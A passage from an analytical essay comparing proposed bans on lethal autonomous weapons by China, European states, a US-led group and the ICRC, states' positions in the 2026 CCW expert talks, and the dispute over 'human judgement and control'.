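| Border sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line | No | No | Probably not, if the area is a military objective | Yes |
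| Self-learning swarm with no recall | Only if it also kills regardless of target | Perhaps, if its launch orders do not count as control | Yes, if nobody can anticipate and control its effects | Yes, for the same reason |

None of the proposals would ban the ship-defence gun, the radar-seeking munition or the drone with an operator. Even the ICRC, which wants a broader ban, would regulate such weapons instead of banning them. A military could keep its Phalanxes and Harpies, but it could not send a Harpy to a place where nobody could foresee what else it might hit.

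The drone with an operator falls outside the ICRC's ban for a different reason. The ban applies only to autonomous weapons, and under the definition that the expert group adopted in September 2026, a weapon is not autonomous if people have determined the specific target. The ban would therefore not stop a soldier from marking an individual on a screen and letting the drone fly the last kilometre by itself. This drone differs from the weapons the ban covers because somebody has looked at this particular person and decided to attack him, although many people would still consider it a weapon that targets a person. If the drone lost him in a crowd and picked someone else who looked similar, the exclusion would no longer fit, and the ban should apply.

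Only the ICRC would ban the sentry gun. China would not, since someone can presumably switch the gun off and it does not learn. The European ban would not cover it either, because it stands where a commander put it and fires under rules he approved. The American-led articles come close to describing such a gun. They allow a commander to operate an autonomous weapon within a location that is itself a military objective, in order to deny the enemy access, and they suggest warnings so that civilians can keep away. A government that had fenced and signposted a strip of its border could argue that its gun met every requirement in the articles.

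The ICRC would answer that crossing a fence does not show who a person is. The person could be an enemy soldier, a deserter with his hands up, or a farmer looking for a lost animal. A government might be right that hardly any civilians would enter a marked military zone on a quiet border, but war and hunger drive people across fences, and the gun would fire at them too. If a guard had to approve each shot, the gun would not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and none of the bans would apply.

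The swarm shows how little China's proposal covers. The swarm is lethal, learns beyond what its makers expected, and cannot be stopped, so it has most of the features on China's list. But if it attacks only tanks, it does not kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and China's ban would not apply. In that case, China's proposal would ban none of the five weapons in the table. The European ban might not cover the swarm either, if an officer had ordered the launch and set a boundary. The American-led proposal looks stricter here than both proposals based on control, because its test is whether people can foresee what the swarm will do.

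### Blinding lasers

If the narrow bans cover so few weapons, it is reasonable to ask why states should spend years negotiating one. China defines autonomous weapons as lethal, indiscriminate systems that have no human oversight and cannot be shut off, according to a US Congressional Research Service summary reported by Breaking Defense. Commanders would probably not want such a weapon, because one that does not follow orders is as likely to ruin an operation as to win it, and it might attack the army that launched it. China wrote in its own paper that autonomy is meant to better accomplish missions "assigned by human beings", and a weapon outside all control could not be relied on to do that.

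Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the experiments on automation bias, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that debates about bans concentrated on autonomous weapons although "those systems aren't being developed yet". Her claim was too strong for autonomous weapons in general, since armies already had the Phalanx and the Harpy, but it is much more plausible for the weapons that China and the European group wanted to outlaw.

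China's 2022 paper suggests following the example of the CCW's fourth protocol, on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995, before armies had used such weapons in war. Like the ban China proposes, that protocol is narrow. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not ban the lasers that armies use to measure distances or guide bombs, even if one blinds somebody by accident. It also does not expressly ban developing or producing blinding lasers, so China's 2018 idea of a ban on use alone had a precedent in the same convention.

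The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads, and that military powers may accept a ban that does not restrict their other equipment. But it does not fully answer the objection that China's proposal would ban a weapon nobody wants, because armies were seriously considering blinding lasers when the protocol banned them. By 1995 a Chinese state company was offering one for sale, and the United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. No army appears to be considering a weapon with China's five characteristics.

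The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is a closer parallel to the laser protocol, because it covers weapons that armies might soon want, such as sentry guns and drones that hunt infantry, which have obvious military uses. It also identifies the banned weapons in a similar way. The protocol defines them by what a laser is meant to do to a person, and the ICRC by whether the target is a person. China and the European group would define them by how much human control is left, which is a matter of degree and harder to judge by looking at a weapon.

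A better argument for a narrow ban is that armies could end up building an uncontrollable weapon without ever deciding to, even if they don't want one today. Some of its features are useful separately. A drone that needs no radio link is more valuable when an enemy jams the links, but its operators may be unable to recall it. Software that learns during the mission is more valuable when the enemy keeps changing its decoys. An army under pressure could add such features one at a time, and a ban agreed early might stop it before it adds the last one.

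For that purpose, though, the ban would have to apply before a weapon had all the bad features. A rule against weapons that both learn after launch and cannot be recalled would do this, and would cover the tank-hunting swarm. China's list would not, because it also requires the weapon to be indiscriminate, and using an indiscriminate weapon is already illegal.

### Positions in 2026

None of the governments that proposed narrow bans submitted a new version to the expert group in 2026. Apart from the chair's summary, the working papers listed by UNODA (2026) came from Egypt, Turkey, the ICRC and a non-governmental organisation. States expressed their positions mainly by responding to the chair's drafts.

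China had kept its narrow approach but stopped pressing the list of five characteristics in its formal papers. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, refers to balancing "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and does not mention the characteristics. In August 2026 China tried to limit the definition to weapons designed primarily to kill people, which would have had a similar effect to the list. On 3 September its delegate called the latest draft a compromise and said China still had some unanswered concerns, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript.

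France has taken almost the opposite approach to the definition. In September 2025 it argued that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching" (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Several other delegations agreed, and stressed that including a weapon in the definition did not mean prohibiting it. France's position is consistent with the 2022 paper. With a wide definition and a narrow ban, most autonomous weapons would fall under the rules for partially autonomous ones. In 2025 France, Germany and nine other European states submitted a paper on the "human element", which mostly concerns regulation (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025)).

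On 3 September, three of their 2022 partners spoke about the chair's draft. Finland was ready to support it as it stood, and Sweden could accept it if it brought consensus. But Norway's delegate said that the text "hardly reflects the ambitions" with which Norway had begun, and that it would be hard to accept anything weaker.

The United States was still recommending the draft articles in 2024, in a submission to the UN on autonomous weapons. Its preference for voluntary norms at the November 2026 review conference is consistent with the articles, which create no obligations. Turkey, which belongs to none of these groups, went further on 4 September, saying that the expert group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to the UN transcript.

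Supporters of a wide ban accepted a text that did not include it. The ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but asked states to add the missing ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also urged governments to support the text as a basis for negotiations, as long as they only strengthened it. Ireland described the September version as "very solid", and Pakistan thought the group had made a lot of progress in three years. Chile also joined the consensus, but insisted that the text was a starting point.

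Chile also objected that the chair's draft of 3 September no longer contained an earlier paragraph 34, which had prohibited states from manufacturing autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion too, but the Philippines said it understood the reasons and supported the chair's decision. New Zealand thought states could have kept the substance in less prescriptive words.

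The deletion made that draft narrower in one respect than most of the narrow bans. The European group would have banned the development and production of the weapons on its list, and the United States and its allies had written their first article partly "to prevent the development" of unlawful weapons. The draft's remaining prohibitions were based on IHL, and Peru singled them out for support. They are closest to the American-led proposal and do not include China's five characteristics, the European ban on weapons completely outside human control, or the ICRC's ban on targeting people.

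Many states still wanted a binding protocol. According to JURIST, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one at the review conference. All of them except Brazil, whose ambassador was chairing the expert group at the time, had co-sponsored the 23-state paper of 2022. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. That number does not show how many would accept a wide ban, because a government can support a treaty but want it to prohibit very little.

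## Why some states want only a narrow ban

States that want a narrow ban and states that want no new law give many of the same reasons, because most of these reasons are arguments against a wide ban. Some are about combat, such as missile speed or drone jamming, and others are about rivals, timing and the need for consensus. Journalists and analysts also attribute unstated motives to governments.

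### Seconds to stop a missile

According to a machine-made United Nations (2026) transcript, Singapore objected during the last week of the expert group's talks to an Irish proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that air defence threats arrive within seconds, so a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States likewise argued that less human involvement may be more appropriate for some defensive weapons. Its examples were the Phalanx, the Patriot and the warship combat system Aegis, which can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

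The time available is the distance at which the defender first sees the threat, divided by the threat's speed. The distances and speeds below are invented but realistic.

| What is approaching | Distance when first seen | Speed | Time until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 6 km | 300 m/s | 20 seconds |
| Faster missile | 6 km | 900 m/s | Under 7 seconds |
| Lorry | 2 km | 20 m/s | 100 seconds |
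| Running soldier | 300 m | 5 m/s | 60 seconds |

The defenders cannot use all of this time. If they have to destroy the missile at least a kilometre away to avoid its fragments, they have about 17 seconds against the slower one and 5.6 against the faster one. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, one operator has about four seconds for each. A radar that detected the slower missile at 20 km would give the operator over a minute. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had roughly that long, which was enough time to decide to fire but not to identify the aircraft.

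Speed is therefore a good reason not to require a person to approve each shot at a missile. Norway, which supported wording close to Ireland's, replied that this wording did not require constant direct control. It meant that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. A ship's captain could satisfy this by deciding when to switch the Phalanx to automatic mode, and by switching it off when an airliner comes near. Norway wanted to keep the ability to switch it off because the legal duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

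The argument is much weaker for weapons that target people. A guard watching a border on camera has a minute to look at a running soldier and decide what to do. A government that wanted automatic sentry guns might answer that a soldier already in range can shoot in less than a second, but a machine gets no more warning of that shot than the guard does, unless it fires at everyone who might be about to shoot. The government might also answer that a hundred soldiers could attack at once. A guard who saw them coming could then mark them as one specific group of targets, and under the expert group's definition the gun would probably not count as autonomous.

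Weapons meant to shoot down missiles can still kill people, as happened to the Tornado's crew. A rule that allowed autonomy only against missiles would also have to require a target profile narrow enough to exclude aircraft carrying people.

### Weapons already in service

Many armed forces already own weapons that a broad rule might cover. The United States told the UN that for decades, and "without legal controversy", states have used weapons that select and engage targets, including Aegis, the Patriot and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Russia argued in its 2024 submission that states should not put existing highly automated systems in a "special" category that needs immediate bans. India's working paper for the expert group, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), would exclude all uncrewed vehicles, and any weapon already in use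 with a human in or on the loop.

Governments also want to protect weapons they plan to buy or sell. Many states produce and export uncrewed combat aircraft with autonomous capabilities, according to the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025). Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, said in September 2026 that the expert group's report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or require anyone to share source code or training data (United Nations transcript).

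The record of these weapons is less reassuring than the American description suggests. In 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, and Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Neither case was a legal dispute about autonomy, and the crew of the Vincennes made the decision to fire. Still, these weapons have mostly defended ships and bases against missiles and aircraft, so their record is poor evidence about a drone that hunts vehicles in a town.

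Protecting existing weapons is also a weaker reason to oppose a wide ban than it first appears. The ICRC's proposal would leave both the Phalanx and the Harpy legal, and even a stricter treaty could exempt particular weapons by name. India's exemption for weapons "already in use" would be harder to apply, because a navy could keep an exempt gun for thirty years and replace its software ten times. The treaty would have to specify when an upgraded weapon becomes a new one.

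### Jammed radio links

An operator who controls a drone by radio loses control if the enemy jams the signal. Russia made a related point in its submission, saying that a high degree of automation lets weapons work in "dynamic combat situations" and varied environments while remaining accurate enough to comply with IHL.

In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links and satellite navigation that small drones depend on. Even without jamming, operators often lose the video feed in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Drone makers on both sides have tried two main solutions. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the operator keeps full control. Others carry software that keeps following a target after the operator has marked it, so the drone can finish the attack without a link.

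The tracking software controls the drone only briefly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour that loses its link 500 metres from the target will hit it about 18 seconds later. A person has also chosen that target, so neither a narrow nor a wide ban based on the expert group's definition would affect the drone.

Jamming is a stronger argument against a wide ban when it covers a large area. Cables have a limited length and can snag, and an operator who cannot see behind the enemy's lines cannot mark anything there. An army might then want drones that fly in and find tanks by themselves. A treaty that required a human decision at the time of each attack would forbid such attacks, even in an area with no civilians. The ICRC's proposal would allow them, provided that the targets were objects and that people could anticipate and limit the effects.

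Armies do not yet seem to rely on drones that can strike independently. Activists say these have been used in a few instances in conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their limited use after more than four years of heavy jamming in Ukraine suggests that cables and tracking software have met much of the need, or that drones are still not good enough at finding targets alone. If they improve, the military case against a wide ban will become stronger.

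### The claim that autonomy saves civilians

The United States argues that new bans could harm civilians by slowing the development of "smart" weapons and leaving armies with "dumb" ones. It says software could combine data from different sensors to identify targets more reliably, and weapons could strike a particular point on a target from a chosen angle instead of aiming at the target as a whole. It also says commanders who understand a situation better could wait longer before attacking, which would give them time to take more precautions. India and Israel agree that autonomy could help armies comply with IHL. Russia adds that these weapons can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes".

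Most of the American examples do not require a machine to choose the target. Better sensors can help a person decide, and a drone can aim precisely at a lorry that a person has picked. The United States also mentions a system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. This shows that taking control away from people can save lives, but the system does not decide whom to kill. Missile defence is a better example of why a machine might need to choose targets, because a gun that protects a town from rockets may have to do so to be fast enough.

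Greater precision can also lead to more attacks. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes with an older weapon that kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike, or 40 in total. A new weapon halves that rate, but it is so cheap and quick that the army makes 300 strikes and kills 60 civilians. The United States could reply that the right comparison is with what the army would have done otherwise, and that 300 precise strikes might replace an artillery bombardment that would have killed far more people. The American submission does not include casualty figures that would show which outcome is more common, so its claim is plausible for particular weapons but unproven for autonomous weapons in general.

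Russia's reference to moral and religious attitudes is the least persuasive part of this case, because a soldier whose conscience stops him from shooting a child has not made an error. A machine does not panic or take revenge, which would sometimes protect civilians, but it also would not refuse an unlawful order.

### Rivals and timing

A government may fear that a treaty would restrict its own armed forces but not its enemies'. Governments seldom say this directly in the Geneva talks, but some come close. Russia often refers to "legitimate defence interests". The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) praised the expert group for including all the key states that research these technologies. The United States warned that efforts without all interested states could lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches". The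 Associated Press attributed a simpler motive to both countries, a wish for "a freer hand" to develop such weapons. They may have both motives, and one cannot tell from their public statements which matters more.

Two hostile states might both be safer if neither had drones that hunt soldiers, but each could reasonably fear giving them up while the other kept them. Neither could easily reassure the other, because software is hard to inspect from outside. A narrow ban avoids this problem because a state gives up nothing useful, so it loses little if a rival cheats. For the same reason, the ban does little to restrain either side.

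The fear can lead states to leave even weapons treaties they have already joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. Supporters of a wide ban on autonomous weapons can answer that armies would give up less than they fear if they could still use ship guns, radar-hunting drones such as the Harpy, and drones whose targets an operator has chosen. This answer is convincing for the ICRC's proposal, but less so for a treaty that also banned the Harpy, which is useful against the air defences of a well-armed enemy.

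Governments also say it is too early for new law. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the talks, the United States said it did not want to fix conclusions that new technology would make obsolete. In 2024 it still thought the time was not right, and wanted states to look first for gaps in existing law. On 16 November 2026 a Russian Foreign Ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, also said the time for new restrictions had not come, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026).

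Limits on targets, areas and times do not depend on the software, although rules about a particular kind of software would have aged badly since 2020. Armies also buy more autonomous weapons each year, so waiting gives them more to protect from a ban, and governments that now say it is too early may say in ten years that the weapons are too common to prohibit.

### The most that consensus allows

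Several European governments argue that a modest text that every state accepts is better than a strong one that the main military powers reject. They made this argument in September 2026 about the expert group's compromise text, which is not a narrow ban, but the same reasoning applies to one. Norway called the compromise text "maybe the only landing zone" the group could realistically hope to find, according to a machine-made United Nations (2026) transcript. Denmark, which could support the draft as it stood, pointed out that the draft was not a treaty and that states could adjust the details later.

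A ban has little effect on states that stay outside it, so there is a strong case for including the military powers. In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained. Since these states did not support even a resolution that created no new rules, they were unlikely to accept a wide ban soon afterwards.

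However, there is no evidence so far that a modest text wins over the reluctant governments. The compromise kept only prohibitions based on existing IHL. Russia, the United States, Israel and several other states still considered calls for a protocol premature and excessive at the November review conference, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026). By then, supporters of a wide ban had given up a great deal without getting treaty negotiations. The Europeans can reply that they kept the military powers in the talks and that states can still strengthen the text while drafting an instrument, though any of the reluctant governments could also block that.

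### China's own programmes

China says its position balances humanitarian concerns and military needs. Some analysts suspect that it chose a narrow ban to get credit for supporting a ban without restricting its own weapons programmes. In 2018 CNAS described China's approach as "strategic ambiguity", citing the air force's drone-swarm contest.

The wording of China's 2022 proposal supports the claim that its ban would require armies to give up little, since none seems to want a weapon that meets all five of its criteria. The wording is weaker evidence of China's motive, because a government that sincerely feared uncontrollable weapons but wanted to keep useful ones might write a similar list. The European and American-led proposals would also leave most known weapons alone, so analysts who infer bad faith from a narrow text should be prepared to infer it from those proposals too.

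A better test is whether China accepts limits on weapons it might want. In 2026 it tried to restrict the definition to weapons designed primarily to kill people, and proposed removing the references to the scale, duration and area of an operation. Both moves fit the analysts' explanation. But China also proposed a legally binding instrument in 2022, which the United States and Russia did not want, and states could later tighten a weak treaty.

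### Accountability, dignity and the spread of weapons

Supporters of a wide ban have practical answers to some of these arguments, but they also have objections that better sensors would not resolve. Panama told the expert group that states need human control to establish who is legally responsible when an attack violates IHL. In his 2024 report, UN Secretary-General Guterres found "widespread recognition" of the link between control and accountability, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*.

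Their opponents answer that somebody is already responsible. Russia says this is the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use, and India says it is the operator or user. The United States says that a state remains responsible for everything its armed forces do. It adds that automatic logs of a weapon's actions could make investigations easier.

These answers identify a responsible person, but that person may not be guilty of anything. Suppose a Harpy kills the crew of an ambulance that has parked next to a radar. The officer who launched it had studied recent pictures, chosen a quiet hour and followed every instruction. Even with a complete log of what the drone did, there may be no crime and perhaps no violation of IHL, because the officer acted carefully and in good faith. The same can happen when a pilot mistakenly bombs the wrong house. Supporters of a wide ban therefore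 have to show that autonomous weapons would make such cases more common if they want to use accountability as an argument against autonomy in particular. This seems likely, because more of the important choices would fall to engineers and testers who never see the battlefield, as the Patriot shootdowns suggest. But a treaty could deal with much of the problem without banning the weapon, by requiring states to investigate every such death and compensate the families.

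The objection from dignity applies even if the weapon never makes a mistake. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes an October 2023 appeal in which Guterres and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". The idea is that a decision to kill someone should be made by a person who can recognise the victim as a human being, which a machine that matches a body to a target profile cannot do.

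One difficulty with the moral case for a wider ban is that artillery crews also rarely see the people they kill, and a dying soldier may not care whether a person or a machine chose him as a target. The United States argues that if a new weapon protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refusing to. Russia says that the principles of humanity and the public conscience cannot alone justify a ban.

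However, states have banned weapons before for reasons other than the number of deaths. The CCW prohibits blinding lasers, even though they leave their victims alive, but permits bullets, which can kill. The artillery comparison is also incomplete, because a person at least decides to fire artillery at a particular place for a particular reason. Dignity therefore seems a serious argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people, though it is a much weaker argument against a drone that searches for and attacks empty radar stations.

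India accepts that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines raises questions of human dignity. It says that any new framework should therefore cover only weapons designed for use against humans, not those designed to attack objects. The ICRC wants to ban all autonomous weapons designed for use against humans, while India would ban only the fully autonomous ones that nobody could use lawfully.

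Human Rights Watch points to what happened after armies acquired cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Its representative told delegates in May 2025 that people in populated areas had suffered the effects in every conflict where the representative had documented these weapons (Human Rights Watch). Researchers tend to go where civilians have been harmed, so this does not show how often armies kept to empty deserts, but it does show that the original assurances failed to protect many people. Human Rights Watch also shares the ICRC's worry about use by the police, which rules limited to armed conflict would not prevent.

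The United States has answered fears about proliferation and escalation by saying that responsible states have used autonomous weapons for many years without causing either. Its main examples are large defensive systems that few groups could buy or operate. A small drone with software that recognises people would be much easier to copy, smuggle or steal. India says the risk of terrorists misusing these weapons is "of grave concern", and Russia also wants to keep them away from non-state groups, but both oppose the treaty that supporters of a wide ban think would help.

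A ban could not stop a determined group from fitting image-recognition software to a commercial drone. The Takshashila Institution points out that AI has already spread widely through civilian uses. A ban could still reduce the number of reliable, mass-produced weapons in military stores, where armed groups often get their best equipment. To do so, it would have to cover production and transfer as well as use. It would also have to cover the weapons these groups would want, and none of the narrow bans does.

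### Why India, Israel, Russia and Turkey resist a binding ban

Russia rejects even a narrow ban that would demand little of states, because it objects to the principle of singling these weapons out. At the UN in 2023, its delegate opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using them, according to the official UN record. In its 2024 submission, Russia said states should avoid dividing the weapons into "good" and "bad" ones, which is roughly what any two-tier approach does. It considered even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature.

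Russia does say that a control system should allow a human operator, "or the upper-level control system", to intervene and if necessary deactivate the weapon. That upper-level system could be another machine. Russia also defines lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance", which might exclude a Harpy because it is itself a munition. So even a strict ban might restrict Russia very little if it used Russia's definition. Its opposition seems better explained by a wish to make its own decisions about human control, and perhaps to avoid a first treaty that others could later extend.

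Israel has a more technical objection. It told the UN in 2024 that international law contains no requirement of "human control", and that control, predictability and reliability are at most useful means of complying with IHL. In its view, even a prohibition phrased in these terms, as the European ban on weapons "completely outside human control" is, would cause legal and practical problems. Israel could accept the ban's practical effect and still fear that the phrase would make control a legal standard, which courts or later negotiators might apply to other weapons. Israel also thinks that judging a weapon's legality requires considering how an army intends to use it, as well as its capabilities.

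A ban worded entirely in the terms of existing law would avoid much of this problem. The 2019 agreement on weapons incapable of lawful use was worded this way, and Israel joined the consensus. But Israel also says existing law is sufficient, so it sees little reason to repeat the prohibition in a treaty.

Turkey fears being bound by rules it never accepted. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and requires legal reviews of new weapons. Some treaty rules can still bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law, if states in general follow them and regard them as law. When Turkey accepted the expert group's report in September 2026, it therefore insisted that the word "must" in the report refers only to each state's existing obligations, and denied that accepting the text meant recognising these rules as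 customary law. From Turkey's point of view, even a narrow treaty could be risky if it also required legal reviews or detailed precautions.

India is closer to accepting a narrow ban than the other three. Its 2025 paper supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and regulating the rest. But India wants each state to implement the regulations according to its own policies, and it describes safeguards such as automatic deactivation as voluntary best practices. In another statement, India said it favours binding arms control instruments in principle, but that much more work is needed before negotiations can begin. It was willing to support a political commitment in the meantime.

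Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, explain India's view that existing law is adequate by pointing out that the CCW's own protocols regulate what weapons do, not the technology behind them. Their example is blinding lasers, which states banned while continuing to use lasers for other purposes. But IHL already applied to lasers before 1995, and states still thought a new binding protocol was worth negotiating. The example is therefore better evidence that a narrow treaty can add to existing law than that existing law is adequate.

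## The dispute over the words "judgement" and "control"

Governments that consider existing law adequate are especially wary of the word "control", because a treaty that required it might oblige them to do more than the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already do. The expert group has therefore argued at length about one paragraph of its text, including the order of a few words. If a treaty required only human judgement, an officer could comply by thinking carefully before launching a Harpy, but if it also required control, the officer might need a way to call the drone back.

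### Four formulas

The debate has produced four main phrases, which would require different things of that officer.

| Phrase | Who has used it | What it might require of the officer |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Campaigners since 2013, and many states that want a wide ban | Enough information, time and means to decide on each attack, and perhaps to stop it |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon, in Directive 3000.09 | A considered decision to launch a drone whose design allows for one |
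| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The expert group's chair, in his drafts of 2025 | A considered decision, plus limits or supervision that suit the place and the mission |
| "Control and human judgment" | The chair from August 2026, and the adopted report | A considered decision, plus controls that may be automatic |

"Meaningful" sets a minimum, since it implies that some human control is too slight to count. "Appropriate" could also set a minimum, but it leaves more discretion to whoever decides what is appropriate, usually the army that wants to use the weapon.

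The American defence department issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 version. Under the directive, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or use human control as the standard. An officer who cannot influence a drone in flight may therefore have exercised enough judgement by deciding when and where to launch it.

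The rest of the directive is stricter than this phrase. A weapon has to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commanders' intentions. Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS who annotated the text, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The directive also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, whereas negotiators in Geneva removed explainability from the expert group's report. So the United States already accepts, for its own forces, some of the limits that supporters of "meaningful human control" want. But the Pentagon can change its policy at any time, and other countries' militaries don't have to follow it.

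The chair offered "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. According to Varella, Brazil considered the phrase an elegant way to reflect that the control people need to have depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its mission. Ireland thought, for example, that a weapon on the open sea, with hardly any civilians nearby, might need less direct control than one in a city.

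Human Rights Watch worried that governments would apply this idea backwards. If an enemy jammed all radio links over a town, for example, an army could say that very little control is appropriate there because no more is possible. Human Rights Watch argued that the level of control should determine whether a context is appropriate, so an army that could not control its drones over the town should not use them there. Stop Killer Robots made a related point in September 2026, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. It said that the level of judgement and control should always be the same, namely sufficient, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. That is a fair objection to the word "appropriate", although states would still have to agree on what is sufficient.

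### The May 2025 consultation

The chair's draft of 12 May 2025 contained the compromise phrase, and delegations debated it online on 28 May. Supporters included Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC, though Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". Sweden later said the phrase was already a concession for many states, because they had supported "meaningful human control" for years.

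Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia said the phrase had no general relation to international law and was so subjective that states could interpret it differently. The United States agreed that interpretations differed, and objected to combining judgement and control "in a single package", which it thought would make the problem worse. It wanted the group to set out the existing rules in detail and specific measures for following them.

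Some supporters of the phrase agreed with the Americans on the legal question. The United Kingdom acknowledged that IHL does not itself require human control, but considered control essential for complying with it. Australia said that neither treaties nor customary law imposes a separate duty of control, and that control is a means of obeying the law.

The difference between a duty and a means matters when an attack is otherwise lawful. Suppose a commander has little control over a drone but takes every precaution the law requires, and the drone destroys two tanks and harms no civilians. The commander has broken the law if control is a duty of its own, but not if it is only a means of obeying IHL. A government that accepts the Australian and British view can therefore support strong language about control without accepting any new obligation.

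Austria replied that the phrase was not far from existing law. It cited Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I and Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The United States answered that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such. Both countries were partly right. Under the law, attackers must respond to new facts during an attack, but Rule 19 requires them to do only what is feasible, and an artillery crew, for example, cannot stop a shell it has already fired.

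Austria also argued, more simply, that states are free to make new law. They did so when they banned cluster munitions, and the campaign group Article 36 reminded the meeting that the CCW exists partly to make new law. The absence of a duty in existing law is not by itself a reason against creating one. The American complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed, and Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice. Article 36 described the phrase as shorthand for the more specific rules elsewhere in the draft, which would make the strength of those rules more important than the phrase itself.

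### Who judges and who controls

South Africa and Australia told the May 2025 meeting that judgement and control are different things. South Africa said that judgement is higher-level decision-making about when, how and under what conditions to use an autonomous weapon, while control concerns the direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process. It described authorising the weapon's use and engaging a target as separate forms of responsibility, and wanted the text to state both explicitly to ensure accountability.

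Australia had a similar idea of judgement, which it saw commanders and others in the chain of command as exercising when they decide, for example, to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. But its idea of control was much broader and included design, testing and the parameters that people set beforehand.

South Africa and Australia would presumably both say that a commander who orders the launch of a Harpy drone exercises judgement. But nobody controls the drone under South Africa's definition once it is beyond its operators' reach, while under Australia's, the engineers who tested it and the officers who chose its search area have already exercised control. A treaty that required "judgement and control" could therefore forbid the launch under South Africa's definition and allow it under Australia's.

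Pakistan offered another distinction in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. Under this distinction, judgement means deciding, under IHL, whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all feasible steps to reduce it. Control is the ability to act on those decisions, for instance by starting or stopping an attack or by changing its method or target. It also includes setting the weapon's target profile and where and for how long it can operate.

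Pakistan's version seems the most useful of the three because it explains why a person needs both judgement and control. To stop a Harpy drone from hitting an ambulance, an officer needs enough information to judge that the strike is about to happen and enough control to prevent it. Germany saw less of a difference between the two, because people inevitably use judgement when they control a weapon's software and operations.

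### The reversed word order

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law, and that states "should ensure" this through measures on targets, area, time and deactivation. But it did not ban weapons that people cannot control in this way. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control. It treated the choice between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" as less important.

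The chair did not turn the paragraph into a ban, and the argument moved to what the phrase should contain. In March 2026 Egypt proposed that the text require human judgement and control throughout the weapon's life cycle to ensure compliance with IHL. It hoped to satisfy both the states that wanted a firm requirement and those that saw control only as a means of obeying the law. By July the draft referred simply to "human judgement and control" and dealt with context in a separate paragraph. It also stated that this did not imply constant direct human control.

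In August the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead. The word "human" describes both nouns in the old phrase but seems to describe only "judgment" in the new one. The chair told the session on 1 September that several delegations had found placing "human" directly before "control" unclear and ambiguous (United Nations transcript).

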